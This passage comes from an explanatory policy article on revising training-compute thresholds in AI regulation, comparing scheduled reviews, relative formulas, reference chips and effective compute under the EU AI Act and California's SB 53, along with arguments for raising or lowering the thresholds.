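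| Reference chip | The agency that chooses the chip | With each generation of chips | Chip specifications | Ignores training methods |
| Effective compute | Whoever chooses the reference tests | After each model is trained | Compute and test results | No agreed way to measure it |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that it writes itself. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it would more than double in those six months.

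The article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of reasons to change the threshold, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable, while better hardware only makes the same model cheaper, so more companies can afford to train one. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover a constant level of capability, and better hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to spare smaller companies. They think that the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to "the most advanced" models, requires the threshold to move with those models. They also criticise the article for leaving out two other reasons, a better understanding of which models are dangerous and changes in how well society can cope with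 them.

The Commission can designate models below the threshold based on criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, test results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. Designation suits an exceptional case such as R1, because it doesn't affect other models of the same size. It works poorly if there are dozens of such models, or if the developer has already published the parameters and anyone can keep a copy. Erben and colleagues note that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can also designate models below it.

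**Scheduled review.** California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The legislature would still have to pass a new law to change them. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest checking at least every couple of months whether an update is needed.

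Frequent changes to a threshold make it harder for developers to plan. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish the range in which they expect the next threshold to fall, so that a new number doesn't surprise a company partway through a training run. But a company that knows the timetable can schedule a run or an announcement to its advantage. For this reason, they would keep an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs and prefer a permanent expert body to occasional committees.

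Any forecast could fail badly if AI systems start to speed up AI research. In 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, that process became self-sustaining even without more computing power. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs, so Tadepalli does not present it as a probability. The result was most sensitive to the rate of efficiency progress, which regulators would also need to know to revise a threshold.

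A formula could set a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. This needs no new decision each year, but the threshold can jump. Before February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 operations, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. When xAI released Grok-3, trained with about 4.6 × 10^26, the threshold would have risen ninefold to 4.6 × 10^25. Mistral's largest model, at 2.1 × 10^25, would then have fallen below the threshold, and the duties attached to it would have ended because xAI had released a larger model.

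The formula also lets leading developers influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues suggest using the general trend in training compute instead of a single run, which would make the threshold steadier. Neither version would cover a smaller model that matched the leading models through better methods. The EU's comparison of gigafactories with its best AI factory also depends on a machine that someone else operates.

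The EU's tender converts new chips into H100-equivalents, which keeps the required computing power constant even as chips improve. Replacing the H100 with a newer reference chip would raise the requirement. If the reference became Nvidia's B300, a threshold of 100,000 chips would equal 250,000 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic, or 380,000 under TPP, the US measure.

Legislators could index the training compute threshold in the same way, for example by setting it at what 100,000 reference chips can do in a month at 40 per cent utilisation. That is about 10^26 operations with H100s and 4 × 10^26 with Rubins. The threshold would continue to cover only developers with very large clusters, but it would rise even in a year when better methods made smaller models much more dangerous.

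Effective compute is a model's training compute multiplied by the improvement in methods since a reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations a year after that date. If methods improved sixfold in that year, the model's effective compute is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. Across the full range of improvement that Ho and colleagues give, however, it could be anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 10^27.

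A single adjustment would also treat efficient and inefficient developers alike. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently as they did. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Progress can look exponential compared with one older algorithm and be zero compared with another, because the advantage of a design such as the transformer grows with scale even without new inventions.

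Measuring each model separately would avoid the common adjustment but would have the same drawbacks as capability tests. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators not to use effective compute yet. They think it is useful inside companies, which know their own methods and can use it to decide when to run safety tests. A standard set of benchmarks might eventually make it suitable for laws too.

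### What governments have changed so far

None of these methods had changed a major training-compute threshold by late 2026. The EU still used 10^25 and California 10^26, the numbers in their original laws. Executive Order 14110 also called for regular updates, but the Commerce Department made only one proposal before the order was revoked, and it kept 10^26.

The closest Europe came to a review was a study for the Commission's research centre, in which Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They reasoned that the existing threshold would cover too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. The study did not represent the Commission's position, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 kept the threshold at 10^25. California's first recommendations are due within weeks.

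Governments have changed hardware thresholds much more often. US chip export limits and the EU's minimum for gigafactories have both changed since 2022, partly because companies were waiting to sell a particular chip or bid for a particular site.

### Whether to raise or lower the number

The case for raising a threshold is that a fixed one covers more models every year, including those of start-ups and universities. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They regard lowering it as a last resort because that would bring in many older models, unless the law also exempted models developed before a certain date.

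*The Closing Window* (2026) argues the opposite, that governments have to lower the threshold if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute, however many other developers that affects. The number of covered models grows quickly under this policy. Lowering a threshold of 10^25 by a factor of 2.5 each year would bring it to 6.4 × 10^23 after three years. A training run of that size can be done on 1,000 H100s in less than three weeks and costs about $450,000 at 2024 prices.

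Lowering the threshold also stops working eventually, because inspectors can't watch every small cluster. Sixteen H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. After three years of 2.5-fold annual progress in training methods, they could train an equally capable model in about four months. *The Closing Window* accepts that monitoring compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a dangerous model. To hold risk constant for long, governments would therefore also have to slow the spread of better training methods, which is much more intrusive than a reporting rule.

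Heim and Koessler take a position between the two, arguing that a threshold might need to fall at most as fast as algorithms improve, because the same capability can become less dangerous over time. For example, a model that could once break into many systems may no longer be able to if defenders use AI to find and repair software flaws. The case for lowering the threshold is stronger if attackers benefit more than defenders, because the danger then does not shrink.

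In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball objects to a rising threshold because smaller companies soon catch up while staying below it. Part of his evidence is a Cohere model that he reports outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth of the parameters. He also argues that such a threshold adds little because the largest companies already test their models, but voluntary testing doesn't oblige a company to tell the government what it finds.

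A law can use two thresholds if it has both aims. The higher one can rise with the largest runs and trigger expensive assessments of the leading models, while the lower one stays fixed and triggers a short notice or basic security measures. The EU already has two levels, at 10^23 and 10^25, and raising only the upper one would free developers behind the leaders from the heavier duties while keeping them subject to the lighter ones. The lower level would still cover more models every year, so its duties would have to be cheap enough for a university to meet.
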